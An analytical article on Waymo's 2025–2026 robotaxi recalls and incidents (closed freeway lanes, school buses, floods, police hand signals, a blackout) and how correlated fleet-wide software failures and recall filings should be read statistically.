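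California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the department called the driverless freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" and said the latest incidents came after the restrictions and corrective action that followed earlier incidents on 18 May. A week later, Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide. On 19 November it filed recall 26E086, which covers 4,488 cars with its fifth- and sixth-generation systems. Waymo was still working on a remedy, so the cars are staying off freeways for now. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

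Two remedies had therefore failed within seven months. The April changes mainly concerned closures known in advance, but the cars that failed in May drove between cones they should have detected. The June software addressed the cones directly. The published autumn counts begin on 1 October, so they don't show whether that software never fully worked or worked all summer until a later change broke it.

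### Wrong priorities and missed cones

Waymo told NHTSA that its cars had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the work zone, or both. These two faults need different fixes.

A hypothetical planner picks the path with the lowest total penalty. Entering a coned-off lane adds 50 points, and passing very close to a merging lorry adds 80. Just before a closure, the open lane is full of merging traffic and the closed lane is empty, so the planner chooses the closed lane even though it has detected every cone. If entering the coned-off lane added 100 points instead, the planner would choose the open lane. A learned planner may contain no such numbers, but it learns similar trade-offs in training.

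If the car doesn't recognise the cones as a closure, it applies no penalty, so raising the penalty has no effect. Raising it too far is also dangerous, because the car might risk hitting the lorry to avoid crossing a line of plastic cones. Engineers have to set the penalty correctly for many combinations of cones, traffic and speed, and a fix that works in the closures they replay may still be wrong in others.

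A passenger in one of the Bay Area cars told reporters that it "started freaking out" near the merge (The Washington Times, 2026). That fits the explanation about priorities, but one passenger's impression can't rule out that the car had also misread the cones.

### Why several cars failed on the same day

Of the 24 incidents in spring and autumn, 15 happened on three days. If the 13 spring incidents had been independent and equally likely on any day from 1 April to 18 May, the chance of seven or more falling on one day would have been less than one in a million.

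This is likely because the cars run the same software. A closure can last for hours, and each arriving car meets the same cones in much the same traffic. If the policy misreads the cones once, it will probably misread them again. Human drivers make mistakes too, but one driver's mistake has much less bearing on what the next driver does.

Suppose 100 cars pass each closure. If each human driver has a 1% chance of entering the closed lane, most closures get between zero and two entries. A fleet that handles 99 closures perfectly and sends every car into the hundredth has the same average, but one road crew faces 100 cars in a night. In principle, Waymo could prevent further entries after the first, because it can close a stretch of road to its whole fleet. The recall filing gives no times for the seven Bay Area entries, so it isn't clear whether staff had a chance to do this.

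Clean passes are also weaker evidence when failures are correlated, meaning they tend to happen together. Suppose 3,000 clean passes came from groups of ten cars at 300 closures, and all ten cars in a group always behave alike. Those passes amount to only 300 independent tests, so they support a failure rate below one in 100, not one in 1,000.

### School buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and stay stopped until the lights go off. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped but then drove on too early.

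In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the behaviour to a software release dated 20 August 2025, confirming that an update had introduced the fault, as the dates of the affected software had suggested. The software already had a feature that kept the car from holding up priority vehicles such as buses. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way and make it move off. The existing feature became dangerous when a different part of the system changed, so a developer who retested only the new predictions could have missed the problem.

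The first known case was on 22 September, when a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then carried on. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. Waymo installed a fix across its fleet between 5 and 17 November, after what it called "successful validation". When it announced the recall in December, it said the recent fixes were sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

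Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses illegally after the fix. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reported that by mid-January the Austin school district had counted 24 violations since the start of the school year, including several after the fix. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin*… reported another on 25 March. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal query into 2,895 cars to assess whether the fix had been adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete.

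The fix may still have made the failure less frequent. The faulty software was in wide use for only about nine weeks before the fix was complete, while the period since then includes roughly 35 school weeks. NHTSA keeps the total count confidential, but if there were 12 incidents before the fix and 18 after it, most would have come after the fix even though the weekly rate fell by about 60%. NHTSA's finding shows that the failure continued, but not that it remained as frequent.

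A fix can also remove one cause of a failure and leave others in place. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that stopped for a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026 and sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Four other vehicles drove past the bus before the agent answered "No", and the Waymo car then drove past it too. The November fix was for cases where the software classified the car as being in the way. Even if that fix had worked perfectly, this car would still have passed the bus, because the mistake came from the remote agent. Testing whether the robotaxi service is competent around school buses therefore requires testing the remote staff as well.

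In early December, the Austin district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour session with two cars. Waymo has described the work with the district as collecting data on different light patterns. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, said there were another two or three violations after the session. Even a perfect result in the car park would have shown little. If Waymo's cars met 50 stopped buses each school day, 24 violations in about 90 school days would be a failure rate of about 0.5%. A policy with that rate would have a 59% chance of handling 100 test buses without a mistake.

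The safety researcher Koopman concluded early in 2026, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, that the recall had not fully addressed the problem. Waymo has since said that it improved the cars' behaviour further and has received no citations since March. Bot Mutiny could not check this claim in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*… (2026). If Waymo's account is complete, it is good evidence of improvement, because at the pace of the previous autumn and winter the Austin district alone would have recorded about 25 more violations by early November.

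### Floods, hand signals and a blackout

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. The car had perceived the hazard but made the wrong decision about what to do next, so more training at spotting floods wouldn't have helped.

The same day, Waymo began using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was higher. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 cars, Waymo calls this an interim remedy and says it is still developing a final one. The filing dates from 6 May and describes a single event, so it can't show whether the failure happened again.

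A restriction of this kind reduces how often the cars encounter the hazard, but it doesn't improve the driving policy. If it keeps the cars away from 95% of flooded roads, they will still have the same fault on the other 5%. Keeping cars off freeways is more dependable, because freeways are mapped and don't appear suddenly.

One of the November recalls involved police hand signals. A Waymo car had followed an officer's directions at a junction, but then something briefly blocked its view of the officer and a collision followed, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped. The car needed to keep obeying the officer's instruction after losing sight of the officer. If a catalogue of test situations had a single entry for "officer directing traffic", any test in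 which the officer stayed in view would have counted as covering it. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, and a month is too short to tell whether the failure will return.

The car that tried to get round the police on the freeway had encountered a "traffic break", in which a patrol car weaves slowly across every lane to hold traffic back. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*…, describes being confused by the first one, but slowing down and staying behind the patrol car anyway. A person can handle an unfamiliar scene by defaulting to caution around police. The incident suggests that Waymo's policy had no equally reliable default.

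The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025 exposed another shared weakness, though it did not lead to a recall. Traffic lights went out across much of the city, and some Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic until the company suspended its service. Waymo said that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm, and that the outage caused a surge of requests that delayed replies. It also said that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so many of them could handle the situation.

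A backup that is adequate on a normal day can fail when every car needs it at once. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 1,000 cars each ask for help once every five hours, or 200 requests an hour in total, and the staff can answer 1,000 an hour. In a blackout, each car might need help again after ten minutes of driving. The staff could then answer each car only once an hour, so each car would spend about 50 minutes of every hour waiting. A test of one car at one junction without power would not reveal this, because that car would get its answer immediately.

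Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions where the traffic lights are out more decisively, but only another large outage would properly test this change.

### Few injuries, and human drivers err too

In Waymo's favor, almost none of these events hurt anybody. The company reported no collisions involving the closed freeway lanes or the school-bus fault, and says that a car passing a bus could still detect and avoid a child. Hogan, who supports the pause in freeway driving, also doubts that the car at the traffic break would have done much damage, because Waymo's cars are good at avoiding collisions.

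But 24 freeway incidents are too few to show that such events are nearly harmless. If one entry in fifty injured somebody, there would still be a 62% chance of seeing no injuries in 24 entries. Even if all 24 were independent, we could say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 12% of entries cause an injury. The evidence is weaker than that because many of the cars entered the same closures.

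The lack of injuries explains how Waymo's crash rate can be low despite these failures. A car that drives through a closed lane without hitting anything isn't counted as a crash, and the published comparison with human drivers excludes freeways, so all 24 incidents could have happened without changing any of its figures.

Human drivers also pass school buses illegally. Cameras on Austin's 519 school buses now record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year. School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) notes that people commit the vast majority of them. On 12 January, five human drivers passed the bus, as did the Waymo car, which had been the first to stop.

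A fair comparison has to account for how few of the cars on the road are Waymo's. Halfway through the school year, the district would have recorded about 3,500 passes, and Waymo's 24 would be about 0.7% of them. Waymo's cars were doing better than other drivers only if they made up more than 0.7% of the vehicles that met stopped buses. Nobody has published that share, though Waymo's Safety Board considered how often human drivers pass buses before deciding on the recall.

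The comparison with human drivers matters most to someone who wants a low average rate of harm. If Waymo's cars pass stopped school buses less often than human drivers do and injure fewer people overall, replacing human drivers with them would make children safer. The comparison is a weaker reply to someone who expects competence in every type of situation, because it is reasonable to expect a company that can change all its cars at once to make them stop reliably for school buses.

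Shared software can also be a great advantage when a fix works, because Waymo could update its whole fleet in twelve days. The district had to influence human drivers by fining them individually. Hafezizadeh said that the district saw 10,000 to 12,000 violations a year before it installed the cameras, and credited the fall to fewer repeat offenders.

### What the filings leave out

A recall filing lists failures but not how often the cars handled the same situation correctly. Waymo's 11 autumn incidents would be a failure rate of 0.1% if its cars met 10,000 freeway closures in those weeks, and 2.2% if they met 500. Without the number of closures, we also cannot tell how much the June software helped. Incidents fell from 13 in the spring to 11 in the autumn, but the failure rate would have fallen by about 83% if the cars met five times as many closures in the autumn, and risen if they met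 half as many.

Recall filings also depend on somebody noticing the problem. School buses carry cameras pointed at passing traffic, and according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), media reports prompted the agency's first investigation into that behavior. Road crews and highway police are also quick to report a robotaxi in a closed lane. A policy that regularly follows cyclists too closely on quiet streets could keep doing so for much longer, because few people would record it and there might be no crash to report.

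The date of a recall doesn't reliably show when a fault was on the road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), filed in May, covers 1,212 cars that Waymo recalled over software it had started replacing the previous November. The number of recalls is also a poor way to rank companies. A developer that watches its fleet closely and reports faults promptly will file more recalls than a less diligent developer with equally bad software. A bigger fleet also encounters more rare situations, which gives its developer more chances to discover what the policy can't do.

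Some of the missing figures could be collected. Waymo could search its logs to count the stopped school buses, flooded roads and freeway closures its cars encountered, and publish the totals alongside the failures. Within days of the blackout, it had counted the dark signals its cars crossed.
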